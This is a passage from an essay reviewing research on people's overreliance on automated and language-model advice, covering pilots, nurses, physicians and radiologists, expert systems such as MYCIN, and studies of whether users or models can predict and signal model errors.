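People can also make this mistake without a computer's suggestion. The only pilot in the sketching group who chose the eastern route picked each leg separately, always moving away from the nearest storm, and never compared the whole route with a western one. Afterwards, he said the western route was clearly preferable, as did the pilot in the automatic group who had rejected it because of turbulence. Both apparently knew enough to judge the routes correctly but did not use that knowledge when choosing.

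Layton and colleagues called overreliance a "shallow" label because it gives a designer no idea what to change. If overreliance means accepting bad output, the four pilots did overrely. The researchers rejected overreliance as a cause, the idea that people accept advice because they trust the machine too much. Their evidence shows that the pilots didn't accept the output blindly, but it doesn't rule out trust as part of the cause. A pilot who trusts the computer more than himself would probably also look harder for faults in his own route.

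Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, combined the pilots' results with those of 27 airline dispatchers, who help plan flights and change them from the ground. A NASA report, *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, describes the dispatchers' experiment as identical to the pilots' apart from the participants. The 1997 paper also put more emphasis on timing, concluding that a recommendation that appears early in a person's own evaluation can influence both how they see the situation and how they judge the alternatives. Designers often keep a person "in the loop" as a safeguard against brittle programs, but this finding suggests that the safeguard can fail before the person decides anything.

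The pilots' choices in the third case give little reason to blame timing in particular. Pilots in the constraints group saw a route only after asking for one, and three of them still chose the eastern route, compared with four of those who saw it at the start. The two groups also differed in who set the weather limits, so even a large gap could have had another cause.

### Nurses with a risk predictor

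David Woods, who described the hypothetical consultant in 1985, was on Charles Layton's dissertation committee at Ohio State University. Three decades later, he worked with Dane Morey and Mike Rayo, also at Ohio State, on a much larger experiment in which 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses used a modern prediction algorithm. Like the flight planner, the algorithm had a narrow task, which was to estimate how likely a hospital patient was to need emergency care.

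Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated their concern for each patient on a scale up to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, they also saw the algorithm's percentage estimate, annotations that highlighted relevant data, both, or neither. Participants performed well if they rated their concern high for patients who were heading for an emergency and low for the others.

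In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods report that participants did 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, but 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading.

Performance can fall by more than 100% because the researchers measured how well participants separated emergencies from other cases. Suppose nurses working alone rate their concern three points higher for emergencies than for non-emergencies, on average. An improvement of 60% would widen that gap to 4.8 points. A fall of 100% would close it, so the nurses would be equally worried about both kinds of patient. A fall of 120% would bring the gap to −0.6 points, so they would be slightly more worried about the non-emergency patients.

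Participants often got these cases right on their own. Without help, nurses easily judged some of the patients on whom the algorithm did badly, but misleading predictions led participants to misjudge even those patients. The two pilots who later said they preferred the western route were in a similar position. In both experiments, people already knew enough to avoid the mistake, but a suggestion seems to have stopped some of them from using what they knew.

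The researchers' explanation also resembles the one from 1994. They conclude that AI assistance changed how participants thought about the patients, and they reject the idea that participants were lazy or had deliberately left the decision to the algorithm. Their further analyses suggest that participants could not reliably recognise wrong predictions. The conclusion is plausible, but ratings of concern are less direct evidence of thinking than pilots talking through their decisions. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that the annotations did little to protect participants, even when the highlighted data didn't support the prediction.

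This study had 462 participants, so it provides far better evidence of harm than four pilots out of ten. Participants also judged cases without any AI, which gives the study a proper baseline. The direction of the old finding therefore holds for at least one modern narrow system, where people do better with good advice than with no advice, and worse with bad advice.

The figures of 96% and 120% describe the effect of the most misleading predictions, not of a typical mistake, and they apply mainly to students. A change in concern also doesn't necessarily change care, since a nurse whose rating drops from 8 to 6 might still check on the patient. Adjusting a rating partway towards a prediction is sensible if the algorithm is usually right, but it is harmful to adjust just as far when the other data on the screen contradict the prediction.

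Ohio State University's *Data Science Spotlight* (2025) lists two requirements the team drew from the results: to evaluate people and AI together, and to test them with the AI performing well and badly. The first closely matches what Woods asked for in 1985. The second goes further, because an average over all cases could hide a sharp drop in performance on a few of them.

### Physicians with planted errors

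*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with GPT-4o, a language-model assistant that, unlike the flight planner and the risk predictor, can write prose and discuss a case. The trial took place in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 physicians. All had completed a 20-hour AI course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

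The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, along with conventional reference sources. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

Three physicians scored the answers without knowing which group each participant was in. They considered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

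| | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages understate the loss in the cases with planted errors, because the advice in the other three was sound. If the errors affected only the cases they appeared in, the loss there was about twice as large, roughly 28 points in the reasoning score and 29 to 37 points in first-choice diagnoses, depending on whether one uses the raw or the adjusted difference. Physicians would then have picked the right diagnosis in 54% to 62% of those cases. The loss was presumably larger still among physicians who actually read the bad advice. But noticing one error might have made some physicians distrust good advice in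 the next case. Part of the overall loss would then be underreliance, and these estimates would be too high.

The researchers wrote that errors "significantly degrade" performance, but the trial had no group working without ChatGPT, so it can't show how far physicians with flawed advice fell below what they could have done alone, or whether they fell below it at all. They did worse than physicians with good advice, but some of that gap exists because good advice helps. For example, if a physician got 75% of diagnoses right alone, 90% with correct advice and 60% with incorrect advice, the loss from incorrect advice would be 30 points compared with correct advice but 15 compared with no advice.

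The study also can't show whether the course on AI helped, because all the participants had taken it. It does show that many errors can still get through after 20 hours of training, including practice in evaluating a model's output. Most of these physicians probably knew enough to reject at least some of the planted errors, unlike the members of the public whom Bean and colleagues studied. The other group's strong performance suggests this, although that group had correct advice to help them.

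GPT-4o is well behind current models, but this matters less here than in most studies of the same age because the researchers wrote the errors into its advice themselves. The trial tested how physicians respond to mistakes presented as a language model's recommendations, regardless of the model's ability. A newer model would make fewer errors of its own, and physicians might respond differently to advice from a system with a better reputation.

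The researchers attribute the result to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated recommendations. This explanation mostly renames the result, a weakness Layton and colleagues complained about in 1994. One physician could copy a wrong diagnosis without thinking. Another could consider two alternatives, find a small problem with each and return to ChatGPT's suggestion, as some pilots did with the eastern route. Both would receive low scores, and telling them apart would require recordings of how they reached their answers. The trial therefore supports the direction of the old prediction but provides little evidence about the cause.

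### How experimenters influence the size of the effect

Other experiments with planted errors have found much larger losses. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes one by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product.

The machine's first ten suggestions to radiologists reading mammograms were all correct, so that they would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% correctly when it was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

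If every wrong rating in those cases simply repeated the wrong suggestion, the least experienced radiologists accepted right and wrong suggestions equally often, at about 80%, and had a d′ of roughly zero. The most experienced had a d′ of about 0.8. (Some of them may have made a different mistake from the one suggested, in which case their discrimination was better than this.)

| | Bad advice | Compared with | Result |
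|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | One poor route in four cases, from a real flaw in the program | No suggestion | 40% chose the poor route, against 10% |
| Nurses and nursing students | The most misleading predictions | No AI | 96% to 120% worse at separating emergencies from other cases |
| Physicians | Errors planted in three of six cases | Error-free advice | 18 points fewer correct first-choice diagnoses across all six |
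| Radiologists | Wrong suggestions for 12 of 40 mammograms, after ten correct ones | Correct suggestions | 37 to 60 points fewer correct ratings |

This table can't show whether physicians with a language model resist bad advice better than radiologists with a narrow tool, because the outcomes and comparison groups differ. The physicians' figure also includes cases where the advice was good. In addition, the physicians were free to ignore ChatGPT altogether, and about 30% did.

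Even if all four experiments had used the same outcome and comparison, the size of the effect would still depend on which errors the researchers chose. A user who accepts 90% of right answers will accept about 11% of the planted errors if they seem 2.5 standard deviations less convincing than right answers, and about 78% if they seem only half a standard deviation less convincing. Her threshold for accepting an answer is the same in both cases, but her d′, the measure of how well she tells right answers from wrong ones, is 2.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Because d′ depends on the errors as well as the user, it allows a fair comparison between an expert system and a language-model assistant only if their errors are similarly hard to spot.

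Researchers who want to detect an effect have good reason to plant many serious but believable errors. This is a sensible way to find out whether people can be misled, but a poor way to estimate how often a model misleads them in ordinary work, where errors are usually rarer and nobody has selected them. Layton and colleagues used a real flaw in their program, which makes the error more natural, but they also picked the weather that would expose it.

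The older studies therefore correctly predict the direction of the effect for both the nurses' predictor and GPT-4o, although only the nurses' study shows that bad advice is worse than none. Their explanation of the effect also gets some support from the nurses, who misjudged patients they could have judged correctly alone. The older studies don't give a sound prediction of the effect's size, because the pilots' difference of 30 percentage points could be due to chance. The later figures also measure other things, so they couldn't test such a prediction.

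Layton and colleagues also suggested remedies but did not test them. One was to have the computer show the best route on each side of a storm, so that pilots would have to look at the weather to choose between them. They warned that pilots might then consider only the routes on the screen and miss a better one. A language-model assistant can easily do something similar by making the best case for each of two diagnoses. But several pilots in the automatic group had looked at a western route and still accepted the eastern one, so a second option would help only if it led people to scrutinize both equally.

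They also proposed an alert that would appear when a route came too close to a developing storm. Unlike a general reminder that computers make mistakes, it would appear mainly when something was wrong, so it could help pilots tell good routes from bad ones instead of just making them more suspicious. A flight planner can produce such an alert by measuring the distance between a route and a storm. A wrong diagnosis from a language model has no equally simple warning sign, so designers would need other evidence that an answer is doubtful, such as a conflicting test result.

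## Can users tell where a language model will fail?

A user who knows in advance which questions a machine gets wrong can check those answers and accept the rest. A common argument is that this was possible with expert systems, because they covered narrow subjects and used readable rules, but is much harder with language models, which may get an easy question wrong just after getting a hard one right.

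In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, Gans (2026) describes the errors of generative AI as "local" and "opaque". Models are highly competent in some areas and often wrong in others, and a small change in wording can turn a right answer into a wrong one in ways that are hard to predict. Researchers often call this uneven pattern a jagged frontier.

The argument assumes that users of expert systems did know where their machines would fail.

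### Did expert-system users know the limits?

John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its user had common sense and understood the program's limitations. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1984), he gave an example of what could happen otherwise. If a physician told MYCIN that a patient had cholera bacteria in his intestines, it recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die of the untreated diarrhoea first.

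MYCIN showed users when a term was outside its vocabulary, but not when a disease was outside its medical knowledge. If a physician typed the name of a bacterium that was missing from the program, such as the one that causes Legionnaires' disease, MYCIN replied "unrecognized response". But it accepted the word "cholera" and printed a recommendation in its usual form, even though it had been built for meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. Its designers could easily have explained that cholera was outside its scope, but a physician at the keyboard saw no sign of this.

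Experts disagreed about how much this mattered. Some told McCarthy that doctors could use MYCIN if someone kept its database up to date. Others thought it was fit only for experiments because it had no information about its own limitations. McCarthy suspected that programmers underrated their users, and he expected a physician to know that the diarrhoea needed treatment. That is probably right, but the physician would be relying on her knowledge of cholera and might know nothing about MYCIN's limits.

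Designers couldn't state every limit either. Smith and colleagues said systems were brittle because designers couldn't anticipate every situation in which people would use them. Printing the rules doesn't solve this, because a reader would have to notice what the rules left out. For example, someone could read every rule in the water-pump program without thinking of plastic.

So the contrast with language models is weaker than it first appears. Users of expert systems knew what subject the system covered, which ruled out many questions, but they often couldn't tell when a case within or near that subject was unsuitable. McCarthy argued from examples, though, and didn't test what physicians believed about MYCIN.

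### Inferring one skill from another

Researchers have tested what people believe about language models. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied what they call the human generalization function. This is the way people go from seeing a model answer one question to expecting it to answer another correctly or incorrectly. Suppose a person thinks a model has a 60% chance of answering question x correctly. She then sees its answer to a different question, x′, and raises her estimate to 75%. The function gives the new estimate, written b(x | x′), and the change is

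$$\Delta = b(x \mid x') - b(x)$$

or 15 percentage points here.

The researchers collected 18,972 such judgments in an online survey. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered another question, and could then revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 tasks in two standard tests of language models, covering subjects such as law, mathematics and logic puzzles.

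For most randomly chosen pairs, people didn't change their estimates. A correct answer about a television sitcom, for example, wouldn't affect what they expected in arithmetic. When people did revise their estimates, the changes followed fairly regular patterns. The researchers trained BERT, a small, older language model, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair of each kind, BERT ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. It also predicted that people would revise their beliefs more often after a wrong answer than after a right one (46% against 32%).

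These inferences work well for people, since someone who can do advanced mathematics can nearly always do simple mathematics, but they can go wrong with a machine. Vafa and his co-authors imagine two models that both answer every arithmetic question correctly. Model A can do nothing else, while Model B can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus, which students normally learn first.

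Suppose a user has 100 questions of each of these three kinds. She sees Model A fail at calculus, so she gives it only the arithmetic and gets 100 right answers. She sees Model B solve a problem in multivariable calculus, assumes it can also do easier problems, and gives it all 300 questions. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a right answer gains her one point and a wrong answer loses her one, either model leaves her with 100 points. If a wrong answer loses her nine points, she still gets 100 with Model A but 200 − 900 = −700 with Model B. She is then better off with Model A, even though Model B can do everything that Model A can.

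Real models have produced similar surprises. Llama-2 70B, a model from 2023, worked out where one player ended up after a series of position swaps in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question about another player. It also correctly answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy but misjudged which of two simple actions was clearly wrong. In both cases, survey participants who saw the correct answer had become more confident that the model would get the other question right.

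### Did the more capable model do worse?

Vafa and colleagues then compared people's expectations with the performance of eight models. Their score rises when people are confident in answers that turn out right and doubtful about answers that turn out wrong. Doubt about wrong answers counts for more when mistakes are more serious. For a user who would give the model a question if she thought it had at least a 50% chance of answering correctly, GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.569. For a user who required a 99% chance, GPT-4 scored lowest, at 0.379, while the much weaker Alpaca 7B scored highest, at 0.392. The researchers concluded that more capable models can do worse where mistakes are serious, because people become overconfident about them.

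The gap at 99% is only 0.013. It comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions, with BERT's estimates standing in for people's beliefs, so it may well be due to chance. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt a model on the questions it gets wrong. The scores imply that people would have given each model a little over a 60% chance of being right on those questions.

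The score also adjusts for how many errors each model makes, although that number matters a great deal to users. Suppose a weak model gets 50 questions in 100 wrong and a strong one gets 25 wrong. If people accept about 60% of the wrong answers from each, they end up with 30 mistakes from the weak model and 15 from the strong one. The study is therefore good evidence that people couldn't foresee GPT-4's errors any better than Alpaca's, but poor evidence that they would have been safer with Alpaca.

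### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that these wrong inferences come from "human projection", the assumption that whatever is hard for humans is hard for AI. They tested ChatGPT 3.5 on 414 school mathematics problems. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, but whether it solved a problem was not correlated with how many people failed it.

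Participants still expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people found harder. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, participants lowered their estimate of ChatGPT's chances by about 3 points, compared with about 6.5 points for a randomly chosen human. They also lost more confidence after seeing the AI fail a problem that most people found easy than after seeing it fail a hard one.

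Experience only partly corrected this. In a second experiment, participants chose 60 times whether to give a problem to a human or to the AI, and learned after each choice whether it had succeeded. The problems came in two colours. The AI solved 66% of the problems of each colour, while humans solved 78% of the blue ones and 23% of the green ones, so the best policy was to use the AI only for green problems. Because the experimenters had already sorted the problems by colour, participants only had to learn which colour favoured the AI.

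When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 55% of participants found the best policy and 34% chose the AI for everything. When the experimenters presented it as a plain "black box", 73% found the best policy and 15% chose the AI for everything. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that a conversational style can itself make a machine's limits harder to learn. Expert systems, with their numbered prompts and one-word replies, were much closer to the black box.

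*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) similarly reports that people expected an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

### Do errors on easy tasks put people off?

If people treat failures on easy tasks as especially bad signs, a machine that fails on some easy tasks but succeeds on harder ones should lose users faster than one that fails only on hard tasks. Anthis, Cha and colleagues tested this in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026), with 577 American adults and a tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. The researchers inserted the errors, so the results don't depend on the ability of any particular model.

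Each participant first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a simple chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The tool made one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex ones. Participants then bid to use the tool on eight new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The computer drew a random price, and anyone who had bid at least that much paid the drawn price and used the tool. Under these rules, the best bid is whatever the participant thinks using the tool is worth, so someone who expects a 90% success rate should bid 45 cents.

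| Errors in ten demonstrations | Average bid | Best bid at that error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

People bid less when there were more errors, as the researchers had expected, but it made little difference whether the errors were on easy or hard tasks. Bids averaged 23 cents after errors on easy tasks and 25 cents after errors on hard ones. That difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.16) and was clearly below the five cents that the researchers had decided in advance would matter in practice.

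Participants also bid too little, especially for the most reliable version of the tool. The last column of the table assumes that the new diagrams were as easy for the tool as the old ones. Participants had to write the instructions themselves and may have doubted they could do it well, which would explain some of the shortfall.

Dreyfuss and Raux asked what people believed, whereas Anthis and his co-authors measured what people would pay, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. When Anthis and his co-authors also asked how useful people found AI in general, opinions fell slightly more after errors on easy tasks than on hard ones (p = 0.036). People who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. This difference in bids came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

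People may care less about whether a machine fails in a human way than about whether they can see the pattern in its failures. They readily use calculators, for example, even though a calculator's abilities are very unlike a person's. In this experiment, the pattern was about as easy to spot in both conditions, because the errors in each fell at one end of a scale of complexity. Real language models' errors rarely follow such a simple pattern.

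The comparison also can't show whether people learned where the tool would fail, because it averages the bids for all eight diagrams. A participant who learned the pattern perfectly would bid high on some diagrams and low on others, but could have the same average as someone who learned nothing and bid a moderate amount on every diagram.

### Are newer models' failures easier to predict?

By 2024 there was evidence that better models might not fail more predictably. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, found that models generally did better on tasks people considered easy, but even the larger models had no level of difficulty at which users could safely stop checking their answers. Newer models gave plausible wrong answers to questions that older models had often avoided.

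The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam*, a Google DeepMind paper by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026). They gave 18 current models elementary tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The tasks came in 136 families of four closely related versions, and every version was run six times. From these runs, Kelly and colleagues calculated how often a model would be right on a single attempt and how often on all of 16 attempts, four at each version in a family.

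| | Right on one attempt | Right on all 16 attempts at a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Some drop between the columns is inevitable, since 16 attempts offer more chances to fail than one. For the 12 best models, between 61% and 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one version, and the model got the other three right every time. If a model had failed because it lacked a skill, it should have failed several versions of the same task. If Gemini 4 Carbon's failures had been unrelated across versions, it would have been right on all 16 attempts for about 77% of families, close to the actual figure of 80.5%. A user who tried three versions would therefore have learned very little about whether the model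 would get the fourth right.

How hard a task was for people also did not predict whether the models would get it right. The models got 89% of tasks right when all four human testers had solved them, and 93% when only three had. People and models had nearly opposite weaknesses across task types. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved, and did much better at counting objects, which was hard for the models.

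However, Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that at least one of several earlier models had failed, and dropped those that most of their testers failed. This removes most of the questions that are easy for both people and models, along with those that are hard for people, which could hide a tendency for models to do worse on questions that people find harder. Some other tests do show this tendency. *The Shared Word* (2026) reports that models solving Dutch word puzzles generally did better on those that more people solved. Aya Expanse 32B solved 47% of the puzzles for which all three human judgments were right and 18% of those for which all three were wrong. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the puzzles that all the humans got wrong. In another word game, described in *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), models missed the word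 "illicit" 98% of the time, although 84% of people found it. How hard people find a question is probably of some use for predicting model errors across ordinary questions, but of very little use for predicting the surprising ones.

Users could still learn some broad patterns. About 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam* came from misreading an image. Gemini 4 Carbon was right on all 16 attempts for 97.5% of the families in mathematics and symbol manipulation, but only 69.9% of those in vision. It is therefore sensible for users to check anything a model reads from an image, though they still won't know which images it will misread.

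Stronger models also seem less sensitive to wording. *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following* (2025) compares ordinary accuracy with a stricter measure that requires success across ten related prompts. On instructions about word count, GPT-5's score fell from 96% to 88% under the stricter measure, and the smaller Qwen3-32B's fell from 83% to 40%. Failures are becoming rarer, but those that remain can be just as hard for users to foresee.

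### Can the model warn the user?

Users wouldn't need to predict failures themselves if the model reliably signalled which of its answers were doubtful. The signal has to be calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. It also has to discriminate, meaning that confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones. If a model is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every answer, its confidence scores are perfectly calibrated but don't help users decide which answers to check.

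*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured calibration and discrimination in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the newest. The models worked as agents, carrying out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, and then rated their confidence in the result. Calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer-service tasks but not on a broader set of research tasks, where some of the most recent models did worse than older ones. The agents also often failed a task that they had completed on another run.

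Better calibration makes a model's confidence more believable on average, but poor discrimination means that confidence gives users little help in judging whether a particular answer is right. People do respond to confidence signals. *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making*, a study of an automated diagnoser from the expert-system period, found that higher displayed confidence made people more likely to accept wrong diagnoses.

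Models are no better at predicting which questions they will get wrong. *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with a graduate economics exam, had models rate each problem's difficulty without solving it. Their ratings identified the hardest problems but barely tracked their success on the rest. Adding a misleading detail hurt performance most on problems the models had rated as easy.

The evidence on declining to answer is older and not encouraging. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) gave 20 models questions that had no proper answer, such as those that rested on a false premise or left out necessary information. Larger models were hardly better at declining, and extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at it on average. In *Humanity's First Exam*, current models declined to give a definite answer in only 4% of their wrong responses.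 Anthropic's models did express doubt or offer alternatives on 39% of the prompts they failed, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. Kelly and her colleagues didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so these figures don't show whether a hedge is a useful warning.

### Is this still brittleness?

MYCIN's advice on cholera was brittle in the usual sense, because the case lay outside what the program covered. "Brittle" doesn't really fit a model that counts the mugs correctly in three pictures and miscounts them in the fourth, because neither a user nor a designer could name a limit on the model's coverage that excludes the fourth picture.

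The failures are not random, though. GPT-6.2 Astra got about 97.5% of the prompts right on all four attempts and about 2% wrong on all four, and its answers varied on well under 1%. Its weak spots are consistent, but nobody has a description of them short enough to learn. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was sometimes right and sometimes wrong on about 31% of prompts. Asking the same question twice can therefore expose many of the weaker model's errors, but the stronger model would mostly repeat its wrong answer.

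What a user learns about a model's weak spots may not hold for the next version. A physician who had discovered the cholera problem could expect it to remain until someone rewrote the rules. Claude Fable 5.1 answered correctly on a single attempt 85.7% of the time, and Fable 5.2 did so 93.4% of the time, so the newer version no longer had many of the weak spots that a careful user had found in the older one.

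McCarthy called expert systems "brittle" because they were difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers had in mind and usually didn't recognise their own limitations. Language models have largely overcome the problem of scope, but the failure to recognise limits remains. It is arguably worse for users now, because they can no longer use a system's intended purpose to judge where it might fail. The old studies were right that people would get no warning when the quality of advice fell. Teaching users the system's limits works less well for an assistant than it could have for MYCIN, so users have to find most errors by examining the answers themselves.

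## Are a language model's wrong answers harder to reject?

A language model's writing style may make its errors harder to spot. Suppose the technician with the jammed water pump asks an assistant what is wrong. It replies clearly and confidently that the bearing has seized, and explains that a humming motor has power, so something mechanical must be holding the shaft. If she said she suspected the bearing, it may add that she was right.

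A language model's smooth wording might make a user more willing to accept its answers, whether right or wrong. The reasons it gives might make it harder for her to tell right answers from wrong ones, because a wrong answer with a plausible argument looks much like a right one. If an answer seems to confirm what she already believed, she might see no reason to check it.

It would be particularly harmful if users became worse at telling a model's wrong answers from its right ones. Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (1989), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, worked out that an aid's usefulness depends heavily on whether users can tell when the aid, or they themselves, are likely to be wrong. Without that ability, considering the advice and only sometimes accepting it is counterproductive. For example, by the formula for joint accuracy, a person who is right 60% of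 the time and accepts a random half of a 90%-accurate machine's advice will be right 75% of the time, compared with 90% if they accept all of it.

### Plain rules already persuaded people

Expert systems persuaded people without fluent prose. In *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice* (Dijkstra, 1999), 36 of 71 people agreed with an expert system's incorrect advice every time. Even if the other 35 had always rejected it, the group would have accepted about half of the wrong advice.

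The 36 who always agreed reported less mental effort than the others, remembered less and found the cases easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and simply trusted the system. Several of the airline pilots, by contrast, compared routes carefully and still chose the poor one. But Dijkstra grouped people by whether they had always agreed, so those 36 may have put in less effort because they found the advice convincing at first and saw little reason to keep thinking about it.

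An earlier experiment with 84 people suggests where such trust came from. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998) found that people considered an expert system more objective and rational than a human adviser who gave the same arguments. They also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and appeared as if-then rules. The stiff format may have made the advice seem more competent. However, these beliefs don't show how often people would have followed the advice.

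Explanations also made an expert system's advice more acceptable to the 20 practising auditors who evaluated its output in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995). Justifications, which give grounds for a conclusion, changed the auditors' attitudes most. MYCIN's WHY command, by contrast, only displayed the rule in use. Ye and Johnson expected similar results in other fields where decisions are important, depend on judgement and are hard to verify, which is also true of much of what people now ask language models.

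Greater acceptance is an improvement only if the advice is right, and an explanation might work equally well for wrong advice.

### Explanations lower the threshold

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations on right and wrong answers separately. In their main experiment, 308 American adults each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictitious assistant called Theta. Each question had two possible answers, and Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Some of its answers came with an explanation of up to 180 words, which the researchers generated with GPT-4o, and some came with three links to sources. Participants never learned which answers were right.

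The percentages below are the experiment's results. The last two columns apply the formulas for discrimination and the acceptance threshold to them.

| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Discrimination (d′) | Threshold (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
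| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

Explanations made people noticeably more likely to agree with both right and wrong answers. People were slightly better at telling the two apart with an explanation than without one. The experiment therefore suggests that reasons, like the smooth wording in the pump example, make people readier to accept the machine's answers, right or wrong. It doesn't support the idea that plausible reasons make errors harder to distinguish from right answers.

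Discrimination was below zero without sources because Kim and colleagues had chosen surprising facts that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study knew. One question was whether all mammals except the platypus give birth to live young. The correct answer is no, because echidnas also lay eggs. The wrong answer often looked better than the right one before Theta gave any reasons, so an explanation could do little to make discrimination worse. Agreement also includes people who would have given the same answer without help, so the thresholds don't measure only how readily people accepted advice.

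Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, along with population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. People agreed with 69.7% of the answers that came with these contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent (p = 0.002). Kim and colleagues had not assigned the contradictions at random, so the three questions may have differed in other ways. Still, people agreed with most of these answers, even though most adults could have found the Brazil contradiction by dividing two numbers. Nurses had a similar problem when they saw annotations that didn't support a prediction.

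### What people infer from a confident answer

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) found a similar result by having 301 participants read a model's answer and explanation, then estimate how likely the answer was to be right. The models were GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, all far behind current ones.

The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The models' internal confidence ranked the pair correctly about 75% to 78% of the time, but people who saw the models' normal explanations did so only about 59% to 60% of the time, so the explanations left out useful information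 the models had about their own errors. If the scores roughly follow bell curves, these rates correspond to a d′ of about 1 for the models and 0.3 to 0.4 for the people.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right ones from wrong ones. The long versions were 64 to 115 words, the short ones 24 to 34, and the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". People ranked right answers above wrong ones 54% of the time with the long versions and 57% with the shortest. Again, extra reasons mostly lowered people's threshold for accepting an answer.

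Participants had much less confidence in an answer that began "I am not sure" than in one that began "I am sure". When the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, participants were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones for all three models.

However, their own answers to multiple-choice questions didn't get more accurate. Most participants lacked specialist knowledge, so they could suspect an answer was wrong without knowing a better one. When they chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. Honest wording would help more where users who doubt an answer can look it up or ask an expert. Its benefit is also limited by how well the model can predict its own errors.

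### Arguing for a wrong answer

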